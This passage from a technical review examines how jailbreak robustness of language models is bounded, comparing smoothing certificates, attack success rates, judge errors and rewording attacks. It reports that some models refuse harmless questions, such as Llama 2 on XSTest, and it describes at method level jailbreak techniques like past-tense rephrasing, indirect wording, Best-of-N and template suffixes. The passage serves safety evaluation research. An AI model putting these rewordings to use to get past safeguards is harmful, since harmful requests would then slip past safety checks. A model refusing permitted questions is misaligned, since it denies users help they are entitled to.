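At τ = 0.1 the average radius is zero, and a better detector would not raise it, because masking hides a changed token in only a tenth of the copies.

The threshold also limits the radius for longer texts. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times, which raises the number of key words an attacker has to remove. They then certified the Llama-3-8B detector with random replacement. The fourth column shows an estimate of the best radius that this noise allows at β = 0.25. The estimate accounts for the noise sometimes hiding all K key words, in which case the detector should not flag the copy.

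| Copies of the request | Certified radius, β = 0.1 | Certified radius, β = 0.25 | Best possible with this noise, β = 0.25 | Annotated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.82 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

With five copies, the ceiling reaches 14.60, but the certificate at β = 0.25 reaches only 6.62. The threshold τ explains this gap better than the uniform noise that Chen and colleagues blame. The noise hides eight changed tokens with probability 0.25⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is already below τ. Certifying 14 changes at this noise level would take a threshold of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. To justify one that low in the same way, they would have to draw more than a billion noisy copies of each harmless prompt without a false flag. Chen and colleagues say that noise that treats all words alike is more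 likely to remove important information from a longer request, but by their own formula the chance of hiding all K key words is β^K, which falls as K grows.

More noise would also raise the limit. With masking at β = 0.5, the limit is 14 changes. A request repeated five times might still be recognisable at that noise level, but Chen and colleagues report results for repeated requests only at β = 0.1 and β = 0.25.

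### Two halves of different brackets

It is tempting to put the results together and say that the distance to failure lies between 3 and 20. But the two sides differ in almost every respect:

| | Attack | Certificate of 2.02 | Certificate of 6.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | chat model, with or without a defence | smoothed GPT-4o detector | smoothed Llama-3-8B detector |
| Failure | a reply without a refusal phrase | a flag rate below τ | a flag rate below τ |
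| Edits | 20 tokens added at the end | tokens replaced anywhere | tokens replaced after the first ten |
| Token noise | none, or β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |

GPT-4o appears only on the certified side. Llama-3-8B appears on both sides, but the attack targets it as a chat model and the certificates cover it as a detector. A request can fool the detector and still be refused by the chat model, or be caught by the detector and answered by the chat model. The tokens also differ, because the certificates use the repair model's vocabulary of 50,257 entries and the attack uses the chat model's own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal rates and the certified radii are "not directly comparable".

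Closing the gap by raising the lower bound would require smoothing the chat model and proving that its replies stay safe. The proof works if g(x) is defined as the probability that a judge finds the reply safe. But a low threshold makes sense only for a detector, which can block a request after one flag. For a chat model, it would guarantee only that the reply is safe with a probability of at least 0.0046%. A useful guarantee needs a threshold near 1, and at these noise levels the proof can't certify a single changed token even at 0.5.

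Attacking the smoothed detector instead would give an upper bound for the same system as the lower bound. This would take a lot of computation because the attacker has to push the flag rate below τ, and confirming that with 99% confidence takes about 100,000 runs without a flag. The attacker would also have to show that the edited request is still harmful.

### Attempts to bound one system from both sides

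Several 2026 studies each report attacks and guarantees for the same smoothed system, but most don't produce a bracket. Cheng and colleagues list both attack success rates and certified radii for one smoothed Llama-3-8B, but their proof doesn't support the radii. The radii also vary with the attack, averaging 14.6, 15.2 and 14.3 tokens for three attacks, whereas a certificate for the original request can't depend on which attack someone runs against it.

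Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, alter a prompt at random N times, repair each copy, and take a majority vote on whether the chat model refuses. They test the defence with adaptive attacks, and they prove that the vote comes out as a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy gets a refusal with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

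For ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. But α depends on the prompt the model receives, which the attacker chooses. The theorem doesn't show that α stays high after a few edits, so it gives no lower bound on the distance to failure. Lin and colleagues also assume that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of random change, and they call the rate a Lipschitz constant. However, a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't ensure that it rises.

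*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacked and certified accuracy for a detector of malicious network traffic. Robustness under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to a conservative statistical bound based on only 200 noisy copies. A weak attack could also explain the gap, since the attack was transferred from a different model. The two figures are also hard to compare because the attack limits the largest change in any one input value, while the certificate limits the straight-line distance, and only the attack figure excludes inputs that the detector already got wrong.

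*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real bracket. It certifies a safety filter that reads an image and a text together, then runs adaptive attacks on the same filter to assess how tight the certificates are. Each test case pairs an image and a text that are harmless alone but harmful together.

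An attacker can change both the text and the image in such a pair, so certifying each separately isn't enough. Suppose the filter flags 90% of noisy copies and the threshold is 50%. If the worst text edit and the worst image change each lower the flag rate by 30 points, either one alone leaves it at 60%, but together they could bring it down to 30%. Delattre and colleagues therefore solve for the worst combination. For a given number of changed tokens, they compute how far the image can also move, in straight-line distance between pixel values, before the guarantee fails. Like Chen and colleagues, they use a threshold far below 50%.

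## What counts as a failure when the output is open-ended?

The distance to failure d(x) is defined only if every text is either in the failure set or outside it. A chat model that samples its replies may answer the same prompt harmlessly on one run and harmfully on the next. An evaluator has to choose a judge, a decoding rule and a minimum probability of a harmful reply before deciding whether the prompt counts as a failure.

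In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) combine these choices in what they call the jailbreak oracle problem. The problem is to determine, for a given model, prompt, decoding rule, judge and threshold, whether there is a reply that the judge counts as a jailbreak and whose probability reaches the threshold. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, there is only one reply to check. If the model picks at random among its ten most probable tokens, there are up to 10²⁰ replies of 20 tokens. As with any attack, a search settles the question only if it finds such a reply.

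Lin and colleagues also found that small changes to the decoding settings can greatly change how vulnerable a model is. A distance measured with greedy decoding, which most jailbreak evaluations use, may therefore not hold when the same model samples its replies.

### With sampling, every prompt can fail

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. If the decoding rule samples from the full distribution, the probability of a reply is a product of positive numbers, so every finite string, including harmful ones, is a possible reply to every prompt. If a prompt fails whenever the model can produce harmful text, then every prompt fails and d(x) = 0 for all x. The distance would then be the same for a model that rarely produces harmful text and one that often does.

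Many decoding rules discard improbable tokens, which makes some strings impossible. But a harmful reply with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ might remain possible, and it would still make the prompt a failure even though in practice nobody would ever see it.

A threshold solves this problem. Let q(x) be the probability that the judge counts one sampled reply to x as a failure. For a threshold p above zero, define

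d_p(x) = min{D(x, x′) : q(x′) ≥ p},

the distance to the nearest prompt that fails with probability at least p. With greedy decoding, q is always 0 or 1, so d_p is the same for every p and equals the ordinary d(x).

With sampling, raising p removes prompts from the failure set, so d_p rises or stays the same. Suppose the highest failure probability among all texts at each distance from a prompt is as follows:

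| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest q | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Then d_p is 0 for p = 0.0001, 1 for p = 0.001, 2 for p = 0.01, 4 for p = 0.1 and 5 for p = 0.5. Two evaluators could correctly report distances of 0 and 5 for the same prompt and model by using different values of p.

The right threshold depends on how often people will run the prompt. If it fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per sample, the chance of at least one failure in N independent samples is

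1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^N.

If each sample independently fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in 100 samples, 63% in 10,000 and 99.995% in 100,000. Someone who asks once can ignore such a failure rate, but an attacker who automatically resubmits the prompt 100,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Keeping the chance of any failure in 100,000 samples below 1% requires a per-sample failure probability of at most about 10⁻⁷.

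Lin and colleagues' threshold applies to the probability of a single reply, whereas q is the total probability of all harmful replies. The difference is large for long replies. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of ½, the whole reply has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so a model could comply every time without any one reply being likely. To account for this, Lin and colleagues compare each reply's probability with that of typical replies of the same length.

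### Measuring one prompt's failure probability

An attack bound on d_p needs evidence that q(x′) ≥ p for the text the attacker found. A verified bound needs proof that q(x′) < p for every text within some distance. Both bounds are harder to establish than they are for a classifier, where a single run shows whether the classifier fails on a text.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds q for one fixed prompt. The simplest way to do this is to sample replies, count the failures and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind of confidence bound that Chen and colleagues use for smoothing. If none of n replies fails, q is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁷ for a single prompt would therefore take about 46 million replies without a failure.

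The result also depends on the temperature, and raising it makes improbable tokens more likely. In Nazeri and colleagues' example, the model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. At 0.7, the lower end of the interval was zero, so the samples gave no evidence that the prompt fails at any threshold.

Their second method searches the tree of possible replies, where each branch adds one token. It assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next, so when the judge flags an unfinished reply, all its continuations count as failures. Adding up the probabilities of the flagged branches gives a lower bound on q, even if the search has covered little of the tree.

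Suppose the judge checks for one banned word. The model has probability 0.001 of starting its reply with that word. It has probability 0.02 of starting with "The", and the banned word then follows with probability 0.05. These two branches contribute 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.002, so q is at least 0.002 whatever the other branches contain.

To find harmful branches faster, Nazeri and colleagues steer the search in the direction of the difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless replies. They still take each branch's probability from the unmodified model. A poor direction can make the search miss harmful branches, which weakens the lower bound on q but doesn't make it false. This lower bound can give an upper bound on the distance, because q(x′) ≥ p implies d_p(x) ≤ D(x, x′).

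The method works with a list of banned words but not with a judge that checks for refusal phrases. A reply with no refusal phrase so far may still end with one, which would change the judge's verdict.

Sampling can also support an attack bound, provided the attacker draws new samples from the chosen prompt to estimate how often it fails. An attacker who tries 10,000 prompts once each and reports the one that failed may just have been lucky on that run.

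Intervals for q can be very wide. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe reply over 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks per prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bounds average 0.39 and the upper bounds 0.90, and for one prompt the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.95. Because the jailbreaks are drawn at random, even a narrow interval would not rule out a jailbreak that always works.

### Who decides that a reply is harmful?

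All these probabilities depend on the judge, and researchers disagree about what it should look for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) identifies three definitions of a successful jailbreak in the literature: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or its answer achieves the harmful goal. Fewer prompts count as failures under a stricter definition, so the distance to failure tends to be larger.

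The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. It counts any reply that contains none of them as a success for the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this judge and several others with five human raters, who scored 1,361 replies from 17 jailbreak methods by how far the model had been jailbroken. The table compares each judge's scores with the median human score on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

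| Judge | Average bias | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies people scored above 0 | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, language model with a rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

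The refusal list greatly overstated success and tended to rank weak jailbreaks above strong ones. A model can avoid refusing and still give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues re-examined a published jailbreak that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. They found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Their judge therefore gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is.

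The moderation filter makes the opposite error: it misses most of the harm. Its average error over all replies is small because many are harmless, but its average error on the replies that people scored above zero is 0.761.

The two best judges in the table look accurate, but later tests under heavier attack were much less favourable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge to select apparently harmful replies from four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 of these replies and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges, including HarmBench's, were only slightly more accurate than chance.

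This test was unusually hard because it left out every reply that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result therefore shows that judges do poorly on doubtful cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on all replies or how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 replies will contain about ten false alarms even if the model never complies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

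Using several judges doesn't solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A judge was also much less accurate than usual when the other three had all mislabelled the reply.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published error rates for its own judge in October 2026. Maple and colleagues had the judge score each reply on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a reply counts as a violation if it gets the highest score on either scale. The judge passed 16.4% of the replies that humans labelled as violations and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled as safe. Maple and colleagues chose this balance because they considered missed violations the more serious error.

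These rates can't be used directly to correct the benchmark's results, because the judge must make fewer false alarms on the benchmark's replies than on the human-labelled ones. It flagged only 11.08% of the benchmark's replies to plain requests and 18.65% under attack. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe replies there too, it would have flagged at least that share of all replies, even for a model that never misbehaved. Applying the usual correction to the 18.65% gives an impossible failure rate of −42%. The judge probably makes fewer false alarms on the benchmark because more of the replies are clear refusals.

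People disagree too. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a reply treated the behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. A single reviewer labelled the other 819 replies in the set.

Human labels also depend on the instructions given to the raters. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the steps it gave would not work. Souly and colleagues' judge gives a low score to an answer with no useful information. A confident but useless answer can therefore count as a failure under the first standard but not the second.

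### How judge errors affect the two bounds

False alarms from the judge can make the attack upper bound too low. Suppose an attacker finds a text five edits away, and the judge wrongly labels the model's reply harmful. The attacker reports U(x) = 5, but the nearest real failure might be 20 edits away.

If the judge misses a failure, the verified lower bound can exceed the true distance. For example, a proof may show that no text within five edits of x gets a reply that the judge flags, which gives L(x) = 6. But if the judge misses a harmful reply to a text three edits away, the true distance is at most 3.

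With a threshold, the judge can make either error without being wrong very often. If it flags a share f of harmless replies and misses a share m of harmful ones, the measured failure probability is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

If a prompt is a failure when its probability q of producing a bad output is at least p = 0.1, an imperfect judge can misclassify it in either direction. A judge with false-positive rate f = 0.1 and miss rate m = 0 measures 0.145 for a prompt with q = 0.05 and wrongly counts it as a failure. A judge with f = 0 and m = 0.5 measures 0.075 for a prompt with q = 0.15 and misses a real failure. When p ≤ f ≤ 1 − m, every prompt appears to fail, so the measured distance is zero everywhere.

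An evaluator can keep both bounds valid for the true failure set by using a different judge for each. For the attack bound, the judge should flag a reply only when it is clearly harmful, for example after several people have confirmed it. For the verified bound, the judge should flag any reply that might be harmful. The gap between the bounds will usually be wider than with a single judge.

Existing automated judges differ in this way. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two of them with human labels. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT-based judge made this mistake far less often but agreed less with the human labels overall.

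Published results often use a judge that errs in the wrong direction for the bound they report. For their attack bounds of 20 tokens, Chen and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, and Souly and colleagues found that this kind of judge greatly overstates attack success. *C-SafeGen* (2026) has the opposite problem. It computes a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of unsafe output for a given way of generating text, but it uses a guardrail model to classify output as unsafe, so the bound excludes harmful replies that the guardrail misses.

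### Three things a certificate can cover

Chen and colleagues describe three ways to apply randomized smoothing to the safety of a chat model. They differ in the choice of f, the function that smoothing averages over noisy copies.

| Target | What f measures | What a certificate guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detector | whether the detector flags the prompt | the flag rate stays above a threshold |
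| First word of the reply | the probability that the model does not begin with "sure" | "sure" is not the most probable first word |
| Judged output | whether a judge finds the reply safe | the reply is safe with at least a given probability |

The detector, to which all their measured radii apply, is the easiest target, because it reads only the prompt and gives a yes-or-no answer.

A detector's certificate can still limit harmful replies if the system blocks every prompt that the detector flags. With the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, an operator could run the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt and block the prompt after a single flag. A harmful prompt within the certified radius would then get through at most about 1% of the time. This would give a lower bound on d_p for the whole system for any p above 0.01, but it would require up to 100,000 detector runs per message.

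The second target is based on the many optimised attacks that push the model to begin its reply with "sure". The required threshold is 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. The most probable token always has a probability of at least 1/|V|, so greedy decoding can't pick a token whose probability is below 1/|V|.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.999992. Under the masking bound, certifying even one edit would require masking a changed token with at least that probability, so the model would see almost none of the prompt. The guarantee would also be narrow, because an attacker can aim for a different opening word and a model can comply without saying "sure".

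*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also certifies that particular words or phrases do not appear, though against tampering with the training data. It explains that the usual guarantee for classifiers, that the output stays the same, suits generated text badly because many replies differ in wording but not in meaning. Under that guarantee, harmless rewordings would count as failures.

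The third target is the most general, because the judge can check any property of the reply, such as whether it is safe or its code works. It is also the only one of the three that covers the harmful text itself. But at the noise levels Chen and colleagues use, smoothing can't certify a useful probability of safety after even one edit.

Judging outputs also takes a lot of compute. A detector outputs one word for each of the million noisy copies used to compute a certificate, but a chat model that writes 200 tokens per reply would generate 200 million tokens, and the judge would have to evaluate a million replies.

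Another approach limits the output for all prompts at once. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) proposes an upper bound on the probability that a model gives an off-topic reply, even when an adversary writes the prompt. If that bound is below p, then d_p is infinite for off-topic replies, so the evaluator doesn't need to measure edits. However, staying on topic is easier to specify than being harmless, and an on-topic reply can still be harmful.

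### Guarantees over a conversation

A conversation gives an attacker more chances, because they can read each reply before writing the next message. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to bound the probability that every turn stays safe. (They are a different group from the one behind BuFFeT.)

They represent the conversation so far as a point in an embedding space, divided into a safe and an unsafe region. The attacker may adapt to the conversation, but each message must stay within a fixed number of character edits, normally five, of a reference message. Let c be the lowest probability of remaining safe for one more turn, over all safe points and all permitted messages. Then the probability that all k turns stay safe is at least

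c^k.

This falls quickly. With c = 0.95, the bound is 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

Liu and colleagues propose two improvements. The first assumes "safety persistence", meaning that with probability at least b, each turn stays safe and keeps a fixed share of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of b^k, which they present as an improvement when b is greater than c. But b cannot exceed c, because every turn that meets both conditions also stays safe.

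The second improvement groups similar conversations into clusters and assigns separate probabilities to staying in a cluster and moving to another. This can help if the attacker can't easily reach the most dangerous cluster. Liu and colleagues then combine the two bounds with a formula that multiplies the cluster bound by an extra factor of b for every move between clusters. Since b is at most 1, the combined bound can't exceed the cluster bound. But for LLaMA-2-7B after five turns, they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the cluster bound, so the reported figures don't follow from the formulas.

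The table gives their main results with four clusters. The last column shows how often the model stayed safe throughout an attack that moves step by step from harmless to harmful requests.

| Model | Turns | Reported bound | Simple bound, c^k | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% |
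| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 22% |

If the bound of 0.55 for GPT-4o were valid, the chance of a failure within five turns would be at most 45% as long as each message stayed within five characters of its reference. That would give a lower bound on d_p only for thresholds p above 0.45. For LLaMA-2 over 20 turns, p would have to be above 0.98.

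The simple bound isn't proved for these models either. Its formula is correct, but c has to be the worst case over all conversations and permitted messages. Liu and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting how many of about 100 random variants per cluster get a safe reply. If one permitted message in a thousand always broke the model, 100 random messages would miss it about 90% of the time. A confidence interval on the share of safe replies doesn't help, because it only describes the average message.

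Liu and colleagues point out that the models stayed safe more often under attack than the bounds required. A weak attack would also produce that result, and this one used prewritten templates, whereas the original, Crescendo, adapts to the model's replies. The guarantee wouldn't cover Crescendo anyway, because its messages can differ from the reference messages by far more than five characters.

The default judge can also miss failures because it labels any reply with a refusal phrase as safe. It would pass a reply that says "I cannot" and then gives the harmful instructions. When Liu and colleagues switched to a neural classifier, the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.33, while the model's measured safety under the step-by-step attack rose from 55% to 59%.

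## Does edit distance capture how hard a jailbreak is?

Edit distance mostly does not capture how hard a jailbreak is. Changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and an attacker can easily replace nearly every word of a request while still asking for the same thing. Other measures track meaning or effort more closely, but it is harder to prove lower bounds for them.

### Close in edits, far apart in meaning

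Changing one word turns "How do I kill a process?", a question about computers, into "How do I kill a person?" Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the test in *XSTest* from contrasts of this kind. They wrote 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe ones.

The set of all texts within one edit of either question contains both questions, and a correct model must answer one and refuse the other. A correct detector's certified radius therefore cannot exceed K − 1. But if only harmful answers count as failures, a model that refuses everything has an infinite distance to failure. Llama 2 with its original system prompt leaned toward refusing everything. It refused all 200 unsafe questions, one of them only in part, but it also refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Röttger and colleagues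 attribute the refusals of safe questions to "lexical overfitting", or reacting to a word like "kill" regardless of the sentence around it. Some newer detectors are trained to avoid this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs every category of harmful prompt with harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent or framing.

A certificate can even guarantee a wrong answer, because edits within its limit can change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They edited digits by hand within that limit, trying to make people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images, even though the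 proof was correct.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Edit distance does not meet this definition for requests, because "How do I kill a person?" is one edit from "How do I kill a process?" and several edits from most rewordings of itself.

They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance for requests, someone could label any new request without error by checking whether it is closer to a known harmful request or a known harmless one. A perfect measure of meaning would therefore also be a perfect detector of harmful requests. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that is right about most requests, and it doesn't apply to measures of an attacker's effort, which need not follow meaning.

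People are good at judging whether a small edit changes the moral verdict on a text, which an edit count does not measure. For *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), three annotators made this judgement for 200 pairs of texts that differ by a minimal edit, and all three agreed on 193 pairs. An evaluator could use such judgements to restrict a certificate to edits that keep a request harmful, much as Yang and colleagues use synonym lists. But even a short request has millions of single-token variants, too many for people to read.

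### Many edits, little effort

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rephrasing, and 88% when the attacker had 20 attempts. (GPT-4 judged the replies. A second judge, based on Llama-3 70B, put the last figure at 65%.)

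In a harmless example of such a rephrasing, turning "How do I bake bread?" into "How did people bake bread?" takes two word substitutions. Turning "Write a tutorial on baking bread" into the same question takes five word edits and leaves only "bread" unchanged. The attacker's effort is the same in both cases because another model does the rewriting.

The models in that study are old, but 2026 models have similar weaknesses. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful instructions in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if at least one of ten replies was harmful. The most damaging form raised the success rate over the plain instruction by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families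 the larger model had the bigger increase.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how openly a request states its aim. Each of 647 harmful requests had a blunt, a direct and an indirect version, and language models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. In eight tries at each version, Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 1.9% of the blunt versions, 11.0% of the direct ones and 52.6% of the indirect ones.

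Karne had two graders compare the answers with the original request to check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 86% of these, both graders found at least one answer harmful. Four safety detectors that read only the prompt missed between 153 and 321 of the 344, so the same rewording got past both the chat model and the detector in front of it. A certificate for the blunt version would cover the indirect version only if the two were within a few token edits of each other.

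Rewording also changes how models treat requests that could have a good or a bad purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets of five paraphrases of such requests. On average, 25% of the sets got a mixture of safe and unsafe replies. Some of this variation may be chance, because most of the models sampled their replies at the default temperature.

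Once developers know that a rewording works, they can train a model to resist it. Klerings and colleagues cut the success rate of the worst grammatical form from 85% to 8% by training on more varied sentences. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut the success rate of past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0% by fine-tuning it on examples, but it also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. Such fixes may not carry over to other rewordings. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, Hajizadeh (2026) found that a reworded form worked on GPT-4o for 58% of requests but never worked on two GPT-5-family models. Adding a single follow-up turn got one of those two models to comply with 48% of requests.

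A large edit distance doesn't show that an attack works, either. Translation changes almost every token, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages.

Rewording is not always the most efficient attack, either. Xu and colleagues say that attacks on whole prompts need fewer queries and less computation than token-by-token search. But in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds behind the same filter on ten models and found that token search did better. An attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 13% of requests on average, and a gradient-based suffix search on 24%. The best attack, at 82%, puts the request inside a long fixed template and tunes a suffix by random search. It needed little computation,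 but the template alone adds many edits to the original request.

Rewording a short request as another short text can't take many edits, because turning n tokens into m tokens takes at most the larger of n and m edits, since one can replace everything. If a 15-token rewording of a 15-token request works, the attack bound is at most 15, which is tighter than the 20 from Chen and colleagues' suffixes. Edit distance overstates an attacker's effort most when the attacker pastes in a long template or list of examples.

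### Where the distance starts

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse. The distance to failure from such a prompt measures how much an attacker has to change that particular wording, so it can differ between wordings of the same request. If one compliant reply in eight tries counts as a failure, the distance is zero for 340 of Karne's requests in their indirect version and for only 12 in their blunt version. An attacker can choose the wording freely, so one working version is enough to break the model on that request.

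Benchmarks don't always start from refused prompts. The MLCommons judge flagged some replies to unmodified prompts, so those prompts are at distance zero by the benchmark's own standard. Changing a prompt also doesn't always make an unsafe reply more likely. Maple and colleagues report that three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain prompts. The systems may have detected the jailbreak format, or they may have failed to process the altered prompt correctly.

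The distance from an ordinary prompt shows how easily a user could cause a failure by accident, provided the evaluator counts only failing texts that still express the user's original request. One edit turns the question about killing a process into the question about killing a person, and if the model answers that, the distance without this restriction is 1. But the edit changed the request, so the failure wasn't caused by a typo or careless phrasing.

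The distance to failure from an empty prompt is a single number for the whole model. It equals the length of the shortest failing prompt, because any text of n tokens is n insertions away from an empty one. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 1.6 × 10¹⁰ prompts of two tokens. At 10,000 judged replies per second, an evaluator could check all of them in 19 days and, if none failed, establish a lower bound of L = 3. Checking every three-token prompt would take more than 6,000 years. The result would give no information about a particular harmful request, which is usually longer than three tokens.

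### Can other measures have two bounds?

The table compares edit distance with four possible replacements.

| Measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Token edits | count the edits in a failing text | available for small distances |
| Likelihood under an n-gram model | look up the token pairs in a failing text | must cover all sufficiently fluent text |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | run the encoder on both texts | easy only if the detector reads nothing but the embedding |
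| Number of attempts | count attempts until one succeeds | needs a proven limit on each attempt's chance of success |
| Computation | add up the operations the attack used | needs a proof that no cheaper attack exists |

An n-gram model estimates how likely each token is from the few tokens before it. Boreiko and colleagues use pairs of neighbouring tokens, counted in a trillion tokens of text. The perplexity of a passage of W tokens is

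(∏ 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/(W − 1)),

where the product runs from the second token to the last. If a three-token passage has pair probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, its perplexity is the square root of 10 × 1,000, which is 100. Higher numbers mean odder text. An attack counts only if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in a sliding window of eight tokens, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets.

This measure scores a natural rewording low however many tokens it changes, so it reflects the attacker's effort better than an edit count does. The upper bound is easy to compute, but Boreiko and colleagues offer no lower bound, and a useful one would be hard to get because a proof would have to cover every text below the limit, whatever its content. The limit is also very loose. For comparison, a model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity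 of 32,000 on any text. Since the permitted texts include almost all ordinary language, one fluent rewording that jailbreaks the model would refute the claim that no permitted text can.

Likelihood also depends on the language. The filter rejected one of 300 harmful requests in English, but 68.7% of their Finnish translations, 29.0% of the German and none of the Chinese. The meaning was the same, so the differences come from the tokenizer and the mostly English text the counts came from.

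A sentence embedding represents a whole text as a single vector and is meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. For a chat model, a lower bound in embedding distance would have to cover every text, of any length, whose vector lies within that distance of the original's. Finding those texts means working backwards through the encoder, and Sälzer and colleagues' undecidability result suggests that this is hard when texts can have any length.

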